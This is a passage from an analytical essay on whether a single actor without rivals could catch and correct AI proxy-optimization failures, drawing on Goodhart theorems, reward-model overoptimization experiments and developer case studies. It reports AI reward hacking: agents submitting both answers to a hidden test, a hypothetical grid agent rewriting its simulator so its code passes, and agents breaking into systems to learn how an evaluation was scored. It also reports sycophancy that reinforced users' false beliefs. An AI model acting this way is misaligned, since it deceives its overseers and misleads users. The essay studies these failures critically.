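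The designers end up with 14.1, so they have lost nearly all of the improvement but are no worse off than when they started. If they had started from (4, 4, 5, 5), which is worth 18, the same robot would have left them worse off, because it finishes in the same place from either start.

Theorem 1 is the general result that if the robot settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If C were still above its floor, the robot could raise the proxy by lowering C slightly and spending the freed resources on A, so it wouldn't have settled. The theorem assumes that the proxy rises whenever one of its own attributes does, and that more of any attribute always uses more resources. It doesn't show that the result is terrible, because the floor might be quite comfortable.

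Theorem 2 gives the conditions for a loss without limit. Whichever incomplete proxy the human chooses, the robot will eventually push value down to any given level, however low, or below it, if two conditions hold. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, the set of states that are achievable with the available resources and worth at least the given level must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. Going far enough in any direction then either exhausts the resources or pushes value below that level. If the set isn't compact, the robot can push some incomplete proxy as high as it will go while value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

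The website example can't show an unlimited loss, because pushing C below zero would use up resources again under the squares rule, but a simpler made-up example can. It has two attributes whose levels may add up to at most zero. An attribute at level *s* is worth 1 − 2^(−*s*), so each further gain adds less value and each further loss removes more. The world starts at (0, 0), worth 0. A robot that maximizes the first attribute moves the world to (3, −3), worth about −6, and then to (10, −10), worth about −1,022. Only a lower limit on the second attribute can stop the decline. If every point of either attribute were worth the same, the robot could trade one attribute for the other forever without changing the total value, and the theorem's condition would fail.

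Trade-offs often get worse the further they go, so the condition on trade-offs seems reasonable. Whether the condition on floors holds depends more on what the AI controls. A recommendation system can make a website dull and its users miserable, but it can't deplete their oxygen supply. An AI that ran most of an economy could reduce far more things, and by much larger amounts.

Neither theorem involves a rival. The losses they describe must occur, whereas Sourbut and colleagues' delegation games only put a ceiling on losses. But these losses are unavoidable only because the human sets the proxy once and never intervenes again, and a real single actor would be free to stop the robot.

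### Adding a rival

A lone owner who can see total value could switch the robot off at (5, 5, 5, 5) and keep all 20 points. Now suppose there are two websites like this one, and only the one with the higher A + B survives. Neither owner can safely stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), because that gives a proxy score of 10, and the other website can reach 10.2 by raising A and B to 5.1 each and letting C and D fall to about 4.9.

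That first step reduces the other website's total value by less than 0.01, so it hardly looks like a sacrifice. Later steps lose much more, and raising the proxy score from 14 to the maximum of 14.1 removes almost 2 points of value. Both websites finish with the maximum proxy score and a total value of 14.1, and neither is ahead.

A lone owner who can see only A + B finishes there too, because the proxy rises all the way and gives no reason to stop. In this example, then, getting rid of the competitor is worth about 6 points to an owner who can see total value and nothing to one who can't. (Whether real institutions would see the loss in time is a separate question.)

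### What the remedies require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two ways to prevent the loss. One is to limit side effects by letting the robot change A and B only if it leaves C and D unchanged. If the human weighs A and B against each other correctly, every rise in the proxy then also raises total value. From (2, 2, 5, 5), this robot would go to (5, 5, 5, 5) and stop, which is the best possible result. From (2, 2, 1, 1), it would stop at (7, 7, 1, 1), because it can't raise C and D either. Value would increase greatly, from 6 to 16, but still be well short of the maximum of 20.

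The robot has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by limiting how much the robot changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such limits to remain hard to apply reliably.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, the human checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This doesn't help if the robot is wasteful, because it might destroy a huge amount of C for a tiny gain in A before she could react. To be safe, she would have to switch it off immediately. So the remedy needs an efficient robot, which takes from C only what it can use for A or B. At each update, she then chooses for the proxy the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At (2, 2, 5, 5) those are A and B, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) they are C and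 D. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equally worthwhile, so she switches the robot off.

The robot also has to be slow enough for her to keep up, and it mustn't interfere with her ability to change its proxy. She has to know how much each attribute matters at every stage. The model also assumes that she can include any attribute she chooses, and limits only how many she can include at once. She can therefore add community well-being to the proxy as soon as it becomes the most pressing concern, which would be impossible if nobody knew how to measure it. Christiano's worry is mostly about values that nobody knows how to measure.

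Combining the two remedies works even better. If the human puts the most and least worthwhile attributes in the proxy at each stage, and the robot holds everything else constant, the world eventually reaches the best possible state from any starting point. But the combination has all the requirements of both remedies.

A lone owner is also more likely to be able to use a slow robot, because no rival with a faster one can take its market.

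### How much a safe goal would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a designer would have to give a very capable AI to make it safe. It studies objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the AI brings them about. "Cure cancer" is one such objective, and it's attractive because the designer doesn't need to know how to do it. An AI trained to copy what doctors do is instead scored directly on its actions.

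They define catastrophe using two baselines:

- **Contemporary value** is the best result to expect from an AI that knows nothing about the world or about what the designer wants. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, so this is roughly the value of leaving things as they are.
- **Primordial value** is the best result to expect from an extremely capable AI whose objective contains no information about what the designer wants. It would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, and Marklund and colleagues think that almost nothing of value would be left.

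A catastrophe is an expected result below some threshold between the two. The threshold can be close to contemporary value, so "catastrophe" covers futures only moderately worse than the present as well as human extinction.

In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of power outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, which reduces the number of outages, and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures look excellent until a catastrophic blackout occurs. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, since it would struggle to get a single change accepted. All of this could happen at a utility with no competitors, and many grid operators have none.

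Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information that a safe objective must contain about the designer's wishes:

Bits required ≥ D / p

Here D measures how far the safety threshold is above primordial value. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, applied to two weighted coins. The quantity p is the best chance a capable AI has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the ways the world might work.

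The designer has to fix the objective before the AI finds out which outcomes it can achieve, so the objective has to pick out something safe whatever turns out to be possible. This is like asking a friend to book you a hotel without knowing which ones have rooms. If each hotel has a 1% chance of a vacancy, you need to give your friend a list of about 100 good ones to expect one vacancy. Similarly, if each safe outcome has a small probability p of being achievable, the objective has to identify about 1/p of them.

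Suppose results are scored up to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and primordial value plus a small allowance for its variability is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot to specify but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that no designer could supply enough information depends on these rough guesses.

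The theorem also assumes that an AI learns nothing about other outcomes when it learns how good one outcome is, which is clearly false in practice. Someone who learns that a blackout in Paris is bad can work out that a blackout in Lyon is bad too. A second version of the theorem lets the AI generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, using a case where an AI that can reach one outcome in a group can reach all of them. But a group is normally easier to reach than any particular member of it. For example, keeping the lights on is much easier than producing one exact sequence of sensor readings. Generalization might therefore reduce the requirement a great deal.

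Another of their results, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. However little information the designer provides, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure gives a better result than contemporary value. The approach is to keep the AI's behavior close to its harmless, uninformed starting point and let the proxy change it only slightly. This requires that some of those harmless behaviors are better than others. The theorem proves that a suitable level of pressure exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and the improvement could be tiny.

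### When errors in a proxy do harm

Optimizing a flawed proxy isn't always harmful. If an exam score reflects ability plus a small amount of luck, nearly everyone with a very high score is very able. But if a few candidates have stolen the answers, they will get the top scores, and if a university raises its entry requirements, they will make up a larger share of the students it admits.

The result of optimizing an incomplete measure usually depends on whether extreme scores come mainly from the goal or from the measure's error. Statisticians call a quantity heavy-tailed if extreme values are fairly common, as with wealth, and light-tailed if they are very rare, as with height. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use this distinction to study Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.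 They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. These failures are more likely when the error is heavy-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, added a harmless form of the law. If the goal and the error are unrelated, both follow bell curves, and the goal has twice the variance, then about two thirds of each extra point at high scores is real improvement. The score gradually becomes useless for ranking the best candidates against each other, but selecting for a higher score still helps.

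They also show that the damage depends on how the error and the goal are related, not just on how rare huge errors are. In one of their cases, errors are heavy-tailed and the largest tend to occur where the goal is low. Once the score is high, doubling it can cut the expected goal to a quarter. If extreme errors are rarer, the relationship between the error and the goal makes the damage worse, and doubling the score can cut the expected goal to a sixteenth.

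Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply these results to general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the strong form is a plausible default, because a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained and its error can grow along any of them. Nobody can check this directly, because designers would need a mathematical description of what they really want to know how the error behaves, and if they had one they wouldn't need the proxy. They conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers should limit how hard they optimize.

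Their argument about the breaking point is stronger than their claim about the default. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and nobody knows which, if any, describes a modern AI system. Not knowing how the error behaves doesn't make the harmful case likely, but it can justify a limit if the damage would be irreversible, just as someone might drive slowly in fog without expecting a cliff.

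### Experiments with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, measured this kind of rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgment. The researchers examined how performance on the real goal changes as the language model scores higher on the proxy.

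Asking people would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used most of its 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score. They did this either by generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

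The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score mostly kept rising. The curves had simple shapes:

Best of *n*: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original model's, so it measures how far optimization has moved the model. α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. It returns to zero when d is 5, and beyond that the model does worse than it did before optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000.

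Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is mildly reassuring about more capable optimizers, though the experiment compared only two sizes. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early.

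The experiment had one optimizer and no competitor, and the proxy still failed. But Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the gold score. They also expected their setup to leave out two problems: labels that differ from what people really want, and models clever enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Later work found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

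*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested something close to the remedy of updating the proxy. After each round of training, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared the language model's new answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy on those comparisons. Over four rounds, the proxies became harder to exploit and the gold score rose. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every design tested still showed slight overoptimization after the fourth.

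Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Starting each round from the original language model was reliable, while models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. An institution that replaces a bad target may have a similar problem if its staff keep the habits they learned under the old one.

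Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of feedback. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. If feedback is the bottleneck, optimizing harder can't raise the best achievable gain, and the developer risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes instead. The relationship with M fitted the peak scores well. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels it explained about 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight-line relationship.

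Logarithms grow slowly, so getting extra safety from feedback alone takes much more data. When feedback is the bottleneck, doubling the achievable gain takes roughly the fourth power of the data, such as a trillion comparisons instead of 1,000. This is a limit on what optimization can achieve, but it doesn't prove that exceeding it causes a disaster. The experiments also used a model in place of people, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training the language model further.

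By 2026, some AI systems were capable of deliberate manipulation that the 2022 models were too weak for. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes agents that were supposed to find better ways to train AI. Some submitted both possible answers to a hidden test question and compared the scores to learn which was right. Others ran many versions of an experiment privately and shared only the best result. Akhbari also points out that the more attempts a system ranks, the more likely it is that the evaluator has overrated the winner. More search can therefore widen the gap between score and quality even if no agent is trying to cheat.

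### Fixed goals and unlimited pressure

The worst of these results depend on a fixed objective and on optimization that never stops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can no longer guarantee failure once the human can switch the robot off. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem for an objective that the designer sets before the AI learns about the world, and they leave open whether continually updating that objective would avoid catastrophe.

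In the website example, total value is still 19.5 out of 20 when the proxy reaches 12, about 85% of its maximum. Nearly all the damage comes from pushing the proxy through the final 15%, so an owner who stopped near the right point would do almost as well as one who stopped exactly there.

But stopping at 85% isn't always safe. In the example with two attributes, the first move, from (0, 0) to (1, −1), lowers total value by half a point because there were no spare resources to use. The damage could also come suddenly, as in the energy grid example, where nothing visible goes wrong before the blackout.

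Competition makes both assumptions more realistic, because an owner who has to beat a rival's score can't easily change the objective or optimize it less aggressively. A lone owner could adopt the kind of limit that Maier and colleagues want, although internal rivalry might still create pressure to keep optimizing.

Changing the objective also helps only if there is a way to tell what the new one should be. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, each round helped because the gold model could score the new answers by the standard the researchers cared about. A single actor that updated its measures would need people to evaluate results in the same way, including results they don't fully understand.

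## Whether a single actor could notice the failure and correct it

In the website example, removing the competitor saved about six points of value for an owner who could see total value, and none for an owner who could see only the proxy. A real government or developer would be somewhere between these two owners. It could stop without losing ground to a rival, but it would first have to notice that something is wrong and then want to act. AI might help it notice, since a system capable of running an economy should also be able to explain where the economy is heading.

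### Asking the AI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2025 in a long exchange with Kulveit about the paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues. If developers have learned to align an AI with the person it serves, people will ask AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a country. If they learn that one way would cause people to lose all their power, they will choose another. The argument requires only some powerful people to be this careful, and Greenblatt thinks self-interest is enough to make them so, since shareholders and ministers want to know whether a reorganization will leave them with nothing. He doubts that they would all fail to ask until their own organizations had already deceived them.

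These people could still delegate nearly everything. For example, a minister could let AI run the railways and ask it once a year whether she could still take back control. Greenblatt cares about who ultimately decides how to use the proceeds.

Martin used a similar idea against Critch's Production Web. A political candidate could ask a strategy AI whether automated companies are going to kill everyone within 20 years, and then campaign on the answer while there is still time. Governments could use AI to predict where production is heading, and arrest anyone who deals with a rogue system. Martin claimed only that each of these responses had a better than 1% chance of happening. He argued that neither utopia nor a race to the bottom is the default, and that which one happens depends on the details.

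Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if people lose influence gradually, they will have years to study the problem as it develops, and better AI to help them respond. People or AI systems that plan to seize power, by contrast, will fight anyone who tries to stop them, and it may be too late by the time the plot is visible. Davidson thinks this difference is a reason to leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later.

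Having no rivals makes the argument stronger in some ways. Greenblatt makes an exception for problems that people can solve only by coordinating, because two countries can both receive an honest forecast of a ruinous war and still fight it. That exception doesn't apply to a single actor, which has no rival to coordinate with. Another participant objected that if AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, a company that spends days on a real one will lose to its competitors. A single actor can take days to hold the real meeting because it has no competitors.

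A single actor also loses the protection that independent groups could provide. Greenblatt expected that if some organizations drifted away from human interests, everyone else would notice and use the courts to contain them. Another commenter suggested that people who listened to good advice would keep their share of influence even if most people didn't listen. If only 1% did, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but it wouldn't disappear. Where one actor makes all the important decisions, a careful minority has no power of its own.

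### Whether the adviser would tell the truth

Advice helps only if training hasn't taught the adviser to say what its client likes to hear. In Christiano's story of the deceived sensors, each AI looks for plans that people will judge good in hindsight. An adviser trained the same way would predict a disaster only if it expected people to reward the prediction.

An AI adviser would still give honest answers to many questions. One that forecasts tomorrow's weather has to be accurate, because its client will soon see whether it rained. But nobody can check a forecast of a policy's effects on a country over fifty years until those years have passed. Training on such questions has to reward something available sooner, such as whether the answer seems well argued. The adviser then has the same defect as the policies it evaluates, because its trainers also replaced what they want with something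 they can measure quickly.

The flattering AI in Davidson's case against his own view would be a poor adviser for the same reason. He adds that AI companies might stop offering truthful AI on some topics because it made them look bad. The people running a company might not admit this even to themselves, in which case its owners would have no truthful adviser either. States might want AI that justifies what they are already doing. The pressure on companies comes largely from the market, but a world government with no competitors could still enjoy being told that its housing policy was a great success.

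Davidson still thought this was unlikely to be a major threat. People can check an AI's answers on many subjects, and honesty learned there might carry over to subjects where they can't. A developer's employees would also have strong reasons to want the truth, and they could use truthful models internally even if the company didn't sell them.

Another participant, who was fairly optimistic, thought developers could probably prevent egregious lying and tampering with measurements if they wanted to. But this participant also guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI capable of replacing people would be scheming against them. Even without scheming, they put the chance that it would lie and tamper despite some effort to stop it at perhaps 10%. These are rough guesses, but they are high chances of failure for a safeguard that everything else depends on.

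Kulveit pointed out that the adviser may also work for somebody else. He imagined a polite, law-abiding AI telling a citizen that society is indeed on a path to disempowering people, and that avoiding this would require massive reform of the government. In this scenario, the AI can't advise on anything that might destabilize the government, because AI overseers aligned with the government are watching it, so it offers some mental health tips instead.

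This AI hasn't lied to anyone, but the ruler would presumably get a fuller answer from it than the citizen would. With several developers, the citizen might get more help from a foreign one, but under a single actor there is nowhere else to go. Honest advice might therefore let the ruler correct a mistake that hurts the ruler, while doing much less for everyone else.

### Advice that nobody wants

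Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied to Greenblatt with what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom." If people lack wisdom, he suggested, an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences won't create any. Byrnes was arguing both sides, of which this was the pessimistic one, and he said he wasn't sure what he thought overall.

One of Byrnes's examples is Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who imposed price controls. Chávez could have consulted any of the world's best economists, and Byrnes thinks they would all have warned him against them. Either he didn't ask, or he didn't listen, or he wasn't trying to do what was best for the country. Byrnes sees no reason to expect that Chávez would have done better with a choice of AI advisers.

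Another example is the US ban on some COVID testing early in the pandemic. An AI would surely have advised against the ban if somebody had asked. But Byrnes thinks officials were asking different questions: junior officials wanted to know the standard procedure, and senior officials wanted to know which decision was least likely to backfire on them. A helpful AI could have answered both questions correctly without affecting the ban. This problem comes from incentives inside an institution, so it could arise in a world government too.

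Byrnes also uses this argument to dispute Christiano's view that the automated chief executive in Critch's story must be misaligned because its owners ended up dead. Byrnes thinks their deaths don't prove misalignment, because people's preferences conflict. Someone may want to stay alive and also never want to question a cherished belief. If the belief is dangerous, an AI can't satisfy both preferences, and it may be following one of them when it leads the person to disaster. The AI can also change which option a person prefers by dwelling on either the good or the bad consequence of a choice.

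Developers could respond by making AI give more weight to preferences that people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes agrees that this might work, because the wisdom would come from the developers. But this requires the developers to be wise and people to choose an AI that challenges them over one that flatters them. The AI would also be changing people's minds on purpose. People would no longer be fully in control, so the developers would need to get it right the first time.

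A sole developer would find part of this easier because its users couldn't leave for a more flattering competitor. But everyone would then depend on the wisdom of one group of developers. Byrnes hopes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be unusually wise, but he isn't sure they will be.

The law seems too strong if it means that advice can't improve the decisions of unwise people. An official who cares only about avoiding embarrassment would want to know that a ban on testing will be a front-page scandal within a month. Good forecasts can make selfish or timid people behave more sensibly if the consequences will come while they are still in office. Forecasts help much less when the harm will appear after everyone involved has retired, and the failures Christiano worries about may take that long.

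### Constant vigilance

A single actor might not need its AI to be wise, or even fully aligned, if people watched the AI closely enough. A commenter in the 2021 discussion of the Production Web proposed investigating this idea, calling it "safety via constant vigilance". It assumes that AI systems pursue some complicated measure of profit or approval that isn't quite what people want, but have no hidden goals. People would limit the resulting harm through good institutions, close monitoring and less competitive pressure. This could work for years if the problem doesn't get worse.

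The commenter thought this explained part of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano. Critch believes that improving oversight and institutions is sometimes more realistic than repairing the AI, while Christiano thinks fixing the original cause is basically always easier. The commenter also read the story of the deceived sensors as a counterexample to the proposal, because the people in it are vigilant for a long time and still lose.

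A single actor can check its AI as often as it likes, but the labor each check takes also matters. Suppose a government has 10,000 qualified inspectors. A thorough check needs 1,000 of them today, and the number doubles every year as the AI becomes more capable. In a little over three years, a check will need more inspectors than the government has. If the government slows AI progress so that the number doubles only every two years, it has almost seven years. Having no rivals gives it more time in this example by letting it slow down, but it can keep checking thoroughly only if inspection methods improve as fast as the AI. But if the labor needed for each check barely grows, a government with no rivals could keep checking indefinitely.

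An actor that waits for a problem to appear may also find that it is too late to correct it, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He likes the idea of asking an aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment, as long as it isn't the main plan. He thinks this is much safer than asking AI to solve alignment, which requires trusting an AI before anyone knows how to make it trustworthy. But the plan fails if people have already done something they can't undo, or if the remedy takes longer than the time left. Making extremely capable AI generally available, for example, might be irreversible. A sole developer could decide not to do that, but in a crowded market another developer might release it anyway.

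Mowshowitz also distinguishes when people lose any realistic way out from when they die. He quotes a forecast by another researcher, known as Davidad, that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty. If this is roughly right, people could spend a decade in a world that still seems to be working after they have lost the ability to change it. Davidson's advice to respond to problems as they emerge assumes that they will emerge before people lose that ability.

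### Evidence from AI developers

Nobody can observe a world government run by AI, but AI developers have sole control over how they train their own models. Their mistakes give some idea of how an organization finds out that it has relied on a misleading measure. But developers compete with each other, so it is harder to know what a developer without rivals would have done.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published the following month, says the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency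 to flatter users and agree with them, so the company relied on the good results and released the update.

The model was so sycophantic that users quickly noticed and complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The testers' unease had indicated the problem better than the measurements had, but a company would find it hard to operate if any vague unease stopped a launch.

Competition for users may have encouraged OpenAI to release updates quickly and to care about approval, but it may also have encouraged the company to act fast once users were annoyed, because they could switch to another assistant. A monopoly might have been more patient before the launch and slower to correct the problem afterward. It would probably still have been tempted to train on ratings, since they are easy to collect and there are millions of them. The case is good evidence that one organization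 can be misled by its own measures and then recover, at least when the failure is obvious to anyone who uses the product.

Harm that users don't recognize is harder to find. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or take over personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote every message in a romance, including the emojis, and told the user how many hours to wait before replying.

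Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers then found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. A developer who trained an AI on user ratings or on the preference model's scores could therefore reward the behavior they wanted to prevent. Sharma and colleagues allow that the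 ratings may partly reflect a real wish to let somebody else decide, in which case approval would be less misleading than it seems.

Complaints would have revealed only part of the problem. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later said they regretted it and that the words didn't feel like their own. But most of those who acted on false beliefs Claude had supported kept believing them. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions found the pattern because they searched the company's records with a definition of harm already in mind.

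The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next. The classifiers came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why. The assistant, people's trust in AI, or the kind of person who leaves ratings might have changed. So even an organization with complete records can notice that a number is rising without knowing what to correct.

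Rivalry seems less important here than in the case of GPT-4o. Competition can explain why a company wants high ratings, but not why people give them to conversations that may harm them. A sole developer that used the same ratings would have the same problem. But it would be freer to ignore them, because it wouldn't lose a user to a competitor if its assistant declined to write that person's love letters.

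An organization can also check whether a good score reflects a real improvement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) compared ways of improving the behavior of older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a test raised a model's score on that test but didn't improve its results in separate audits. The researchers discovered this because they had other measures to compare with the score. The result has little to do with rivalry, since it comes from comparing training methods inside one company.

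The same experiments give some support to Davidson's hope that good behavior can carry over to new situations. Training a model to *advise people* on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Whether good behavior carries over therefore seems to depend on what the model practices. A government that wanted to use this method would need audits that its AI systems hadn't trained on and that its officials had no stake in. If it promoted people for good audit results, they would start optimizing for those results too.

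An AI might also try to find out how the audit works. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, described such a case in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. During a security evaluation, agents built by OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. METR found that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

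All of these agents came from a single developer, and they became curious about the scoring without any involvement from a rival developer's agents. Commercial pressure might help explain weak safeguards, but it explains that curiosity poorly. The finding about their motive came from an outside investigator. A single actor would have to set up its own investigator and not interfere with it, even when it reported findings that officials would rather hide.

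The investigator's job could also get harder if models learn to solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, because there may be much less to inspect.

### Why a lone actor might press on

A single actor may not stop even if it believes a warning. In Critch's story, the board skips its meetings with the automated chief executive because they slow the company down. The board of a company with no competitors could still skip them because it finds them boring or wants results sooner.

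Impatience can even be rational for a selfish ruler. Suppose he can use a powerful new AI immediately, with a 5% chance of permanent disaster, or spend a year on tests that reduce the chance to 4%. He expects to live another ten years and counts the year of waiting as worth nothing. He goes ahead, because that gives him an average of 9.5 good years, while waiting gives him about 8.6. With these numbers, he would wait only if he expected to live more than 96 more years. He leaves his subjects and their descendants out of this calculation, though they have much more to lose from the extra percentage point of risk.

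If AI greatly extended people's lives, this calculation would change. Davidson expects people to become more cautious once they have long lives and a wonderful standard of living to protect. But the ruler in the example has to decide before he has either, and he may rush because he wants them.

Ambition doesn't require a foreign rival either. Scott's planners had great faith in their designs for society, and a ruler who shared that faith could see a year of testing as a year of needless poverty. People inside a single state also compete for status. Davidson considers whether groups might accept a trade that raised their relative status by 5% over the next twenty years but added 1% to the risk of doom afterward. He thinks most people wouldn't risk death for this, though he can imagine the culture moving that way. Some people might come to see AI as humanity's rightful successor, and they wouldn't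 worry much about a forecast that people will lose power.

A ruler might also have less reason to listen to people than past rulers had. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that dictators have always needed people to work and fight for them, and have had to worry about rebellion if they went too far. A farming policy that failed would eventually leave their soldiers hungry. If machines do the farming and policing, people can be miserable without causing the ruler any trouble.

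Reliance would probably be the hardest motive to remove. Some of the heaviest users Sharma and colleagues describe consulted Claude before almost every action, and one asked whether to shower or eat first. They worried about reaching their message limits, and some kept coming back after saying they would manage alone. A government could become dependent for more ordinary reasons than a person in distress. If AI has run its hospitals for twenty years, switching it off for a month could kill patients, and those deaths would be easy to count. The harm from leaving it on might be slow and impossible to measure. Officials who compared the two using the available figures would keep the AI running.

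A single actor could prepare for this by keeping some hospitals running without AI and training enough doctors to expand them in an emergency. With no rivals, it wouldn't lose ground by spending money on this. But the spare hospitals would probably have worse results than the others, and every year without an emergency would make their funding harder to justify.

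## How much competition forces rivals to give up

A single actor can pay for spare hospitals without losing ground to anyone. This freedom matters more if the hospitals are expensive. If a country with rivals could keep them for a thousandth of its income, competition would be a poor explanation for closing them. If they cost a third of its income, the country might have to choose between its hospitals and its independence. So anyone who blames competition needs to show that protecting unmeasured values is expensive, or that even small expenses put a country far behind its rivals.

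### Saving a little less

In the 2021 discussion of Critch's Production Web, Christiano argued that small expenses put people behind only "very, very slowly." In his example, people save and invest 99% of their income on average, while one person saves 95% and spends the rest on things she cares about. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, her share of it would have fallen by about half.

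He didn't show his working, and a simple model gives a smaller loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, someone who saves a fraction *s* while everyone else saves 99% keeps this much of her original share after the economy has grown by a factor *G*:

Share kept = G^(s/0.99 − 1)

With 10,000-fold growth, the results are:

| Income saved | Original share kept | Growth in her own wealth |
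|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10,000-fold |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 80% | 17% | 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |

These numbers strengthen Christiano's point, as long as the things she cares about cost little of her income. If they cost half of it, her share of the economy shrinks to almost nothing.

She is still 105 times richer than when she started, so a smaller share isn't obviously a disaster. A smaller share becomes a disaster if richer rivals can take what she has. Christiano thought this kind of competition would most obviously do harm through war between blocs that save more and blocs that save less, or through a race for space resources with insecure property rights. He also pointed out that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

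The table assumes that she spends the same fraction of her income however rich she gets, but a decent life might cost roughly a fixed amount. Suppose she needs half of today's income and never more, while her rivals save everything. In the same model, her share falls toward half of what it was and levels off, because half of today's income is a tiny part of what she earns later. A fixed cost therefore reduces her share far less than one that grows with the economy.

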